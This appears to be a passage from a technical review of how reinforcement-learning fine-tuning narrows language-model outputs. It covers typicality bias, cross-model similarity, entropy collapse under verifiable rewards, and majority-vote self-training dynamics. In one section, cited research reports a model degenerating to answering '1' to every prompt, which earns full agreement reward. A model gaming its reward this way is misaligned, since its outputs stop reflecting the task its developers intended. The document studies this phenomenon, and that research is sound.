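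### Raters who prefer the familiar

The reward can also favour a narrow range of answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that human raters prefer familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang et al. found that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model (one with no fine-tuning) gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore still favour conventional answers.

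The tilt formula shows what this does to a policy. Suppose the reward for an answer includes a bonus of α ln π_ref(y), which is higher for more probable answers. The factor e^(r/β) then contributes π_ref^(α/β), so for answers that are otherwise equally good,

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β).

One round therefore raises the reference distribution to a power above 1, as in the toy loop with k above 1. If α is half of β, the power is 1.5, and a 60/40 split becomes 65/35. A weaker penalty sharpens the distribution further. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the power is 6, and the same split becomes 92/8.

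Even with typicality bias, a single round of training stops at π*. If developers keep resetting the reference to the current policy, as Huang and colleagues do, the tilts from each round multiply. With a fixed reward, n such rounds have the same effect as one round with β divided by n. Typicality bias may have a larger effect than this, because the reward could change with the model.

Suppose the power is 1.5 in the first round. If raters go on preferring what the original model found probable, each round adds 0.5 to the total power, which reaches 3.5 after five rounds. If their sense of the familiar follows the latest model, each round multiplies the total power by 1.5, and it reaches 7.6. A 60/40 split then develops as follows:

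| Rounds | Familiarity follows the original model | Familiarity follows the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65/35 | 65/35 |
| 3 | 73/27 | 80/20 |
| 5 | 81/19 | 96/4 |

Both versions approach a single answer if the rounds continue, but only the second is self-reinforcing. It requires raters to like a phrase more because models have started to use it more. That is plausible for people who read a lot of machine-written text, but the evidence from Zhang and colleagues supports only the first version, because it concerns preferences that match a base model.

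Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that requires no training. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for a list alone, or slightly worse. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8 per cent coverage within 100 answers when asked for a list, and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. The model could therefore still produce most of the less common answers when the prompt called for them.

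### How similar are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of finished models. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries. They used an embedding model to convert each response into a vector, or list of numbers, and compared pairs of responses by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

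Different models' responses also resembled one another, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in China and the United States, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, though both come from Alibaba. Training a model on its own samples doesn't by itself explain why it resembles its competitors. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from one another's models, but they could not test this because companies keep training details private.

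In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors on 12 topics and found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model, close to the original result. But they argue that responses to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because two responses to the same request share a topic and usually a format, even if their ideas differ.

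They therefore picked out pairs of responses from the original study that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implies.

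Labelling the idea in each response avoids the problem of interpreting similarity scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Some responses offered several metaphors, but among the 617 that settled on one, the river's share was 85.1 per cent and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so responses to other requests would probably be less concentrated. The river's share was 90.2 per cent for 43 older open-weight models, but their prompt was worded slightly differently, so the lower figure for newer models is weak evidence of improvement.

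We can't tell how much of this concentration is abnormal without human answers to the same prompt. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected responses from crowdworkers to find out, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Rewording the prompt recovered some variety. The most effective rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the original study had not established a need to change how developers train models.

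### Which stage narrows the output?

Studies of finished models cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of other training stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu that compared the stages. Supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity, while direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. DPO trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but its theoretical optimum is the same π*. After preference training, 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, received answers that all had the same meaning. This is hard to interpret as a loss, because a truthful model should often give the same answer to such questions.

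Narrow training examples can have a similar effect. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's repeated stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency toward collapse. Depending on the model and the data, the outputs can be less varied or more varied than the training examples.

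GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on users' requests with GRPO, using a learned reward model. Whether the model lost variety depends on the measure. Semantic diversity, based on the meaning of the responses, fell from 0.220 to 0.193, but the variety of word sequences rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally different answers hardly changed (4.01 before and 3.96 after, with a standard error of 0.25).

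They also tried a modified reward that compensates for the reference's preferences. It picks the good answer with the highest probability under the reference and raises the rewards of the other good answers so that π* gives all the good answers the same probability. With a forward penalty, the number of different answers rose to 4.62, and a second reward model, not used in training, scored the responses higher than those from standard GRPO.

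### Variety that was error or noise

Some of the lost variety was never useful. Suppose a reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, only four of them acceptable. Training that removes the other six lowers the entropy from 2.30 to 1.39 nats, but makes every acceptable answer more common. This is not mode collapse, because the policy has not concentrated on a few of the acceptable answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly warns that very high diversity means random, unhelpful responses.

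This objection applies to any study that compares a model's total variety before and after training without checking the answers' quality. It does not apply to the experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B stopped producing one of two equally correct numbers, or to Dymetman's example, in which the policy abandoned six valid sequences. The same is true of typicality bias, because Zhang and colleagues compared equally correct answers.

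Matters of taste are harder to classify, because raters disagree about which answers are good. If they split evenly between two answers, an accurate reward model gives both the same score, and π* keeps the two in the same ratio as the reference model. If the reward model mistakenly scored one answer 0.1 higher, a 50:50 ratio would become 99.3:0.7 at β = 0.02. Such errors are likely, since Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human judgments for each response or pair of responses, found that reward models matched human ratings less well when raters disagreed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality.

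## Entropy loss when correct answers are rewarded

Errors in a reward model can narrow the range of answers a policy gives. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, but policy entropy still usually falls close to zero. Some of this drop is expected, because a policy that is learning should stop producing wrong answers. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy can improve without lowering entropy, and whether the policy also loses useful ways of reaching the correct answer.

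### From checked answers to token probabilities

Most of the experiments use GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to each problem. A correct answer earns a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage,

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are correct, the advantages are 0.38 and −2.65, so each answer with the rarer outcome affects the policy more. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the group produces no update.

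### The covariance law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out what such updates do to entropy. Suppose an update changes each token's logit by a small amount Δz. The token's probability p then changes by p(Δz − m), where m is the average of Δz weighted by the probabilities. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, and the changes in p sum to zero, so the entropy changes by −Σ Δp ln p. Substituting for Δp gives

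ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz).

The covariance is positive when the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones. Under the natural policy gradient, a variant of gradient ascent that takes equal-sized steps in the space of distributions, Δz equals the learning rate η times the advantage, so

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln p, A).

Under the ordinary policy gradient, pA replaces A.

Three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80 nats. The advantage here is the reward minus its average. If only the first token earns a reward of 1, the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, the covariance is 0.31, and a step with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.77. If only the last token earns the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9, the covariance is −0.15, and the same step raises the entropy to 0.82. When a single token earns the reward, entropy falls if that token's probability is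 above e^(−H), which is 0.45 here, and rises if it is below.

The rise is temporary if the last token is the only correct one. The entropy peaks at 0.99 nats when that token's probability reaches 0.37, then falls toward zero as the probability approaches 1. If the first two tokens are both correct, the natural gradient preserves the 7 to 2 ratio of their probabilities, and the entropy ends at 0.53 nats. Even in this idealized case, the final entropy depends on how many tokens are rewarded.

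In real training the covariance is mostly positive, because models tend to give higher probability to correct answers. Cui and colleagues found that it was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged only 0.003 over all tokens. The top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146. The entropy therefore falls because of a small difference between two much larger, opposing effects. The top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65, which accounts for roughly a third of the overall average.

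### A price for accuracy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They used four algorithms (GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME). On average across 11 runs of 2,400 updates each, 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 updates. By 800 updates, both figures were above 90 per cent.

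They fitted accuracy R to entropy H with the curve

R = −a · exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since e^H is the effective number of choices per token, the formula makes accuracy rise in a straight line as that number falls toward 1. At zero entropy it gives a ceiling of b − a. The curve predicted well. For the Qwen2.5 family, a fit to the first 36 steps predicted mathematics accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME all followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

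Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when it has no entropy left to lose. But accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and slowly later, so plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. Testing this conclusion requires an experiment that keeps entropy high and measures whether accuracy still improves.

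Their two remedies come close to such an experiment. Clip-Cov picks a random 0.02 per cent of tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov penalizes movement away from the policy that generated the batch, but only on the tokens with the highest covariance. Since that reference moves with the policy, the penalty only slows the drift. When entropy levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov's average accuracy over seven benchmarks was also higher than GRPO's, by about two points for Qwen2.5-7B and six points for Qwen2.5-32B.

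The standard remedies, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the original model, did worse. The entropy bonus had little effect at small weights, held entropy steady at a weight of 0.005 without outperforming other methods, and made entropy explode at 0.01. The KL penalty also stabilized entropy, but it reduced accuracy. Cui and colleagues found no relation between the entropy they imposed and performance. They also caution that the fit may not be universal, because other groups have seen different patterns.

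### Holding entropy at its starting level

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the more direct test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured the model's entropy before training, 0.366 nats per token, and used that value as the target for a controller. The controller adds an entropy bonus while entropy is below the target and keeps increasing the bonus's weight. Once entropy is above the target, it switches the bonus off and reduces the weight for the next time the bonus is needed.

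Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, kept rising. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the original model got 20.4 per cent of its answers right. Training raised this to 45.4 per cent with the controller, where final entropy was 0.309, and to 45.0 per cent without it, where final entropy was 0.018. So the gain in accuracy did not require a loss of entropy. The curve may still describe runs without entropy control, but its value at zero entropy is not a general limit on the model's accuracy.

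The two are also only loosely connected in the study's other settings. The last column shows pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers was correct. For the original model it was 68.4 per cent.

| Change from default GRPO | Final entropy (nats) | Answers correct | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (four updates per batch) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
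| Higher upper clipping bound | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Looser lower clipping bound | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Tighter lower clipping bound | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Controller with a target of 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

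The last two rows differ sixtyfold in entropy and by nearly six points in pass@64, but by less than half a point in the share of correct answers. Low entropy thus seems to prevent the policy from solving some problems that it could otherwise solve occasionally, even when its typical answer is no worse.

The relation between entropy and performance varied more outside mathematics. Across the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lower entropy went with more correct answers on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (rank correlation −0.89). On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, the correlation was 0.63 for this model but −0.83 when Jin and colleagues repeated the study with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the IF-Eval correlation changed sign between models, it is of little use for predicting performance.

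*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that training methods with higher entropy did not consistently rank higher on benchmarks. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

In Jin and colleagues' results, choosing tokens by covariance helped preserve variety but made almost no difference to average accuracy, which also qualifies the case for the covariance remedies. Clip-Cov got 45.0 per cent of answers right, the same as plain GRPO, but had the highest pass@64 of any method they tested on the full dataset, at 75.8 per cent. A control that left out the same proportion of tokens, chosen at random from those with positive advantages, got 44.9 per cent right and had a pass@64 of 73.1 per cent. It ended at an entropy of 0.058, compared with 0.209 for Clip-Cov.

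### Why clipping changes the direction

GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of answers. To keep the policy close to the one that generated the answers, it limits the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Above the upper bound, a positive advantage no longer raises the token's probability, and below the lower bound, a negative advantage no longer lowers it.

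The upper bound mainly restricts rare tokens. It does not affect a token with a probability of 0.9, which can never reach 1.2 times that value because that would exceed 1. A token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one batch, and would need about 22 batches to reach 0.5. Raising the bound to 1.28, known as Clip-Higher, reduces this to about 16. In Jin and colleagues' runs, this change reversed the decline in entropy, which ended above its starting level.

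The lower bound has the opposite effect, because it limits how fast tokens can lose probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows in theory and experiment that clipping at the lower bound raises entropy and clipping at the upper bound lowers it. The table is consistent with this, since tightening the lower bound caused more clipping there and left more entropy than the default, while loosening it left slightly less.

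Entropy can also fall without clipping. With one update per batch, the new and old policies are the same when the update is computed, so no token is clipped. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, and its entropy still dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch kept an entropy of 0.118. The learning rate may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues used 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ for such runs and Jin and colleagues used a peak of 10⁻⁶.

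Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under the default bounds and rise faster under Clip-Higher. Less varied training data also lowered entropy. With one update per batch, training on 616 similar problems instead of about 17,000 reduced the final entropy from 0.118 to 0.024 and pass@64 from 74.4 to 69.6 per cent. However, the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 44.1 to 45.1 per cent.

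The covariance law may explain the overall fall in entropy during a run without predicting the change at each step. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves over a run, both large at first and small later. Jin and colleagues compared the two step by step in five settings and found only weak correlations, which they suggest are due to the optimizer. The law assumes plain gradient steps, but developers train language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight using past gradients. The derivation also treats every logit as separately adjustable, although in a real network one weight affects many logits.

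The fall in entropy also differs from the sampling drift in recursive training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, tested whether rare samples keep entropy up. They added a training term that rewards correct answers, and separately varied the temperature at which the policy generated the answers and the temperature of the distribution that the weights on those answers were meant to reproduce. Entropy stayed stable when the weights imitated a high temperature, even though the answers came from ordinary sampling. It collapsed when the answers came from high-temperature sampling but the weights corrected for the high temperature. Entropy therefore depended on the average update, not on whether the policy happened to draw unusual answers.

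### Set points and other destinations

Without intervention, entropy usually falls to zero. In the three-token example with one correct token, certainty in that token is a true attractor, because the reward restores its lead after a small disturbance. Near-certainty in a wrong answer is not an attractor of the average dynamics, because any correct answer the policy samples would tend to pull it away. But if the correct answer has a probability of 1 per cent, a group of eight samples contains it only 8 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the time. The other groups produce no update, so in practice the policy is stuck.

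A policy can also get stuck without low entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Clip-Cov, whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its answers ran to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. At an accuracy of 0.2 per cent, about 98 per cent of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer and so provide nothing to learn from. Clip-Cov rarely intervened during the failure because few tokens met its covariance condition.

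With the same model and checker, entropy ended above its starting level when training used Clip-Higher or only wrong answers. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not by itself determine where entropy ends up. With the controller, the developer chooses the set point. Attempts to correct entropy can overshoot. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. Under Clip-Cov, its entropy oscillated, with swings that shrank over time.

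Entropy returns to a set point after a disturbance, so a set point is not a critical point. Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, looks closer to criticality because it is designed to reach an exact balance. It estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then multiplies the updates that raise it by 1 + c and those that lower it by 1 − c. If the estimated decreases total 3 units and the increases total 1, then c = 0.5 and both totals become 1.5.

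OPEFO does this balancing at whatever entropy the policy already has. It has no target, so nothing pulls the entropy back if the estimates are slightly off. The entropy is therefore only marginally stable, like the ball on a flat table. Xu and colleagues report that OPEFO gave steadier entropy and better accuracy than the methods they compared it with. But both OPEFO and the controller adjust only how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the next token. Self-tuning to criticality would require adjusting how strongly a disturbance spreads through the network or the text.

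### Wording, answers and methods

Token entropy is also a poor measure of what the policy has lost, because variety in wording, final answers and solution methods can change separately. Token entropy tracks variety in wording well. In Jin and colleagues' runs, its rank correlation with the share of distinct word sequences was about 0.88. Variety in final answers ought to shrink when only one answer is right. Variety in solution methods includes, for example, solving a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles.

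Even a very low token entropy is compatible with many different texts. At 0.018 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has about 18 nats of entropy, equivalent to about 66 million equally likely texts. The default GRPO model also still varied its final answers. It solved 71.3 per cent of problems at least once in 64 attempts, though only 45.0 per cent of its individual answers were correct.

Losing a method, by contrast, might barely change per-token entropy. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely methods at a single token and then writes 1,000 tokens either way. That choice contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which averages to 0.0007 nats per token. If the policy abandoned one method entirely, a small increase in the variety of its phrasing would hide the change.

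Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, tried to measure methods more directly. They assigned two answers to the same "strategy" if making one more probable also made the other more probable, and if both responded similarly to updates on the remaining answers. On MATH500, answers that used the same recognizable solution method were much more strongly linked in this way than answers that used different methods.

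Huang and colleagues found that in long training runs on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly. This happened with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, and also when they added a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They explain the drop with two theorems, the first that training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on a single strategy, and the second that a given accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies. They argue that training eventually leaves fewer usable strategies than this minimum, so accuracy has to fall.

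The minimum number of strategies seems too low to support this argument. It covers the whole test set and grows as N^P, where N is the number of problems and P is the accuracy. With 500 problems, four equally likely strategies for each at the start, and 80 per cent accuracy, the minimum is about 185. A policy that kept one strategy per problem would have 500. The minimum exceeds 500 only when accuracy is above 96 per cent, and no model in the study scored that high on MATH500. The measured accuracies are therefore compatible with a single reliable strategy per problem, and something else must contribute to the sudden drop. Cui and colleagues' runs also support this, since accuracy levelled off at low entropy instead of collapsing.

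An intervention by Huang and colleagues gives better evidence that methods matter. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggest four solution methods for each training problem. They then trained the policy on answers using each method and added a penalty when some methods gained probability faster than others. With this approach, Qwen3-4B scored 56.7 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3 per cent with GRPO. That is a difference of four problems out of 30, but the approach also scored highest on the other three benchmarks in the main comparison, for both Qwen models. GRPO with the suggested methods but without the penalty stayed at 43.3 per cent, so showing the policy several methods was not enough without also keeping one from crowding out the rest.

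## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

An automatic check needs a reference answer for every problem, and people can supply few of these for problems at the limit of their ability. Several methods therefore derive the reward from the model's own outputs. TTRL uses majority-vote training, which rewards samples that match the model's most common answer. Each update then changes both the policy and the rewards used in later updates.

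### Why a vote can help

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. The right answer will win a vote among 32 samples nearly every time. Training the model toward the winning answer can therefore raise its accuracy on this question from 40 per cent to almost 100, even though the training uses no reference answer.

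*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls the general process sharpening, which means shifting a model toward the responses it is most certain of. On this account, a model can have hidden knowledge. Its certainty is a fair guide to the quality of a response, but searching all possible texts for its most certain response takes too much computation. Low-temperature sampling roughly approximates this search, one token at a time. Self-training does the search in advance and stores the result in the weights.

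The same account implies a limit, because voting also reinforces any mistake the model makes more often than it gives the right answer. He et al. find that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement all push it toward a sharpened version of its initial distribution. They also report that the number of steps before a model collapses predicts how much it gains from reinforcement learning, which would make self-training a test of what the model already knows.

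### From early gains to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the majority answer among 32 samples per problem. They used three training sets of mathematics problems and measured accuracy on three other sets. With two of the training sets, accuracy peaked at about the same level as with true labels. With the third, a difficult collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose equally fast at first but peaked at about 75 per cent of the final accuracy with true labels. All three peaks were roughly double the original model's accuracy.

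On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply while the majority-vote reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every prompt. This earns the same reward as perfect accuracy, because identical answers always agree.

The text before the answer was close to random. One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Token entropy was therefore very high even though the answers no longer varied. The GRPO model that ended at 0.018 nats per token had low token entropy, but its final answers still differed from one attempt to the next. Neither low token entropy nor collapse is therefore a reliable sign of the other. The text may have become random because once every sample ends in 1, all samples earn the same reward whatever precedes the answer. Only a weak KL penalty then keeps the text coherent.

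Shafayat and colleagues also tested whether the loop itself causes the collapse. They took majority votes from the original model once and trained on these as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to training with constantly updated votes. The fixed labels also contained the original model's mistakes, so wrong labels alone do not explain the collapse, which also required the labels to be updated as the model changed.

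Two other remedies kept the self-training loop. A labelled set of 1 per cent of DAPO was enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse through three passes over the data. The reward on these problems quickly reached about 0.9, which left little for further updates to improve.

### One question with ten answers

Hwang and Hwang explain mathematically when such a loop must collapse. They consider a single question with n possible answers, where answer i has probability p_i. In place of the majority vote, they first analyse a simpler agreement reward. A sample earns the probability that another, independent sample gives the same answer, so the reward for answer i is p_i. The average reward is

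S = Σ p_j²,

and an answer gains probability if p_i exceeds S. With three answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, S is 0.38, so only the first answer gains.

To oppose the collapse, training can include a smoothing term of strength c that pulls the policy toward the uniform one, in which every answer has probability 1/n. Under the natural policy gradient, the probabilities then follow

dp_i/dt = p_i(p_i − S) + c(1/n − p_i).

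The ordinary policy gradient has different speeds but the same equilibria, and each equilibrium has the same stability under both.

At an equilibrium the right-hand side is zero, which gives

p_i² − (S + c)p_i + c/n = 0.

S and c are the same for every answer, so each p_i must be one of the two roots of this equation. If all answers take the same root, the policy is uniform. If two or more answers share the lead, the state is unstable, because any small advantage for one of them grows. That leaves the states with a single leader at probability M, in which each of the others has (1 − M)/(n − 1). The two roots of such an equation multiply to its last term, c/n. Therefore M(1 − M)/(n − 1) = c/n, or

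c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

This curve also shows which way the policy moves when all answers except the leader are equally likely. The leader gains probability if c is below the value on the curve for its current M, and loses probability if c is above it. For ten answers, the curve starts at c = 0.1 when M = 0.1, peaks at 0.278 when M = 0.5, and falls back to zero at M = 1. The outcome depends on c as follows:

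| Smoothing c | Leader must start above | Leader then settles at | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 (any lead) | 0.953 | – |
| 0.15 | 0.161 | 0.839 | Uniform |
| 0.20 | 0.235 | 0.765 | Uniform |
| 0.25 | 0.342 | 0.658 | Uniform |
| 0.30 | – | – | Uniform from any start |

Only the committed states, which have one leader, are stable when c is below 0.1, and only the uniform policy is stable when c is above 0.278. Between these values both are stable, and an unstable equilibrium separates the starting points that lead to each. At c = 0.2, a leader that starts at 0.25 rises to 0.765, while one that starts at 0.22 falls to 0.1, its value under the uniform policy.

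Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training. To keep the policy spread out, c must exceed 0.14 when the leading answer has a probability of 0.15, 0.23 when it has 0.3, and 0.278 once it reaches 0.5. But a uniform policy is a poor goal, since a model that gives all ten answers equal probability is guessing.

### The outcome depends on history

Suppose a developer starts with a collapsed policy and slowly raises c from zero. The leader's probability falls smoothly from 1 to 0.5 until c reaches 0.278, where the committed state meets the unstable equilibrium in a fold and the probability drops to 0.1. If the developer then lowers c, the policy stays uniform until c falls below 0.1, because the uniform state is stable down to that point. The policy then commits again, and the leader's probability jumps to about 0.9. Whether the policy is committed or uniform at c = 0.2 therefore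 depends on whether c is on its way up or back down.

At the lower boundary, c = 0.1, the unstable equilibrium merges with the uniform policy. The uniform policy is no longer stable below that point, but it still exists, so this boundary is not a fold. The upper boundary, c = 0.278, is a fold, and as at other folds, the committed state recovers more and more slowly from disturbances as c approaches it. Training never changes c, so it does not bring the policy to either boundary.

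The width of the window between the boundaries depends on the number of answers. For n answers, the boundaries are 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)). With two answers, both equal one half, so there is no window. With 100 answers, they are 0.01 and 0.253.

The boundaries also depend on the reward. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, they are 0.088 and 0.243 with the agreement reward but 0.363 and 0.766 with a majority vote, so a setting that works for one reward may fail for the other. The original TTRL scripts use a KL penalty of weight 0.001, which is more than 300 times smaller than the lower boundary for a majority vote. The comparison is rough because the penalty pulls toward the original model rather than the uniform policy, but it suggests that the penalty is far too weak to prevent collapse.

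### Why temperature does not help

Raising the sampling temperature makes the samples more varied, but it may not prevent collapse. Hwang and Hwang prove that if training also computes the answers' probabilities at that temperature, the policy goes through the same sequence of states at a different speed. In 62 of 64 simulated runs, the policy collapsed onto the same answer whatever the temperature. Higher temperatures also sped up the collapse. When the training temperature rose from 1 to 2, the time until the leading answer had 99.9 per cent of the probability (measured at a temperature of 1) fell from 950 steps to 100.

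In the toy loop for recursive training, a temperature above 1 prevented collapse because each successor copied the flattened frequencies. In majority-vote training, such a temperature also flattens the samples, but the reward still favours the most common answer.

### A wrong majority stays in the lead

Smoothing, an entropy bonus and a bonus for rare answers are all symmetric rules, meaning they stay the same if the answers are relabelled. Hwang and Hwang prove that no symmetric rule can change the order of the answers' probabilities. Suppose a wrong answer starts with probability 0.4 and the right one with 0.3. To overtake the wrong answer, the right one would first have to become equally probable. But a symmetric rule gives equally probable answers identical updates, so two answers that are ever equal must have been equal from the start, and these were not.

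Exploration of this kind can therefore keep a correct minority answer available, but it cannot make it the most likely answer. That requires information that distinguishes the answers, such as a verifier's judgment. The proof applies to the average update for a single question. Sampling noise can reverse a narrow lead, and training on other questions can change which answer is most likely because the model uses the same weights for every question. He and colleagues report that training on incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning, which the single-question theory cannot explain.

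### Three tests of the theory

Hwang and Hwang first trained a small network to choose among 256 ordered actions, as a robot controller might choose among small steps of a joint's range. Here, smoothing pulled the policy toward a blurred version of itself, and the theory predicts a fold at both boundaries. The smoothing strength needed to prevent collapse varied by at most 9 per cent when they changed the learning rate up to tenfold and switched optimizers. When they applied the smoothing as a separate step after each update, the strength needed rose in proportion to the learning rate.

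They also tried dividing the reward, but not the smoothing term, by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does when used with a KL penalty. The window then disappeared, and runs from spread-out and collapsed starts ended in nearly the same state. As the policy sharpens, the standard deviation grows over most of the range, so the division weakens the reward relative to the smoothing. This negative feedback replaces the sudden jump with a gradual change rather than holding the policy at a boundary.

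The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, so that the researchers could compute the exact probability of each letter. With the agreement reward, they slowly raised c from a collapsed start. In four runs, the collapse ended at c between 0.240 and 0.243, close to the predicted 0.243. When they lowered c from a spread-out start, the model collapsed at 0.103 to 0.119, somewhat above the predicted 0.088. Near that boundary, a letter needs only slightly more than its uniform share of 0.1 to dominate, so sampling noise can start the collapse early. The gap between the two sets of values confirms that the model's state depends on its history. However, most of the questions ended on the same letter, so each run counts as one observation rather than 64.

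In the third test, the researchers used ordinary written solutions and rewarded rare answers by adding −c ln f to each sample's reward, where f is the share of the group with the same answer. Near collapse, a typical group of eight samples that still provides a signal has seven copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The leading answer earns 1 + c ln(8/7) and the other earns c ln 8. The rare answer earns more if c ln 7 exceeds 1, which requires c above 0.514.

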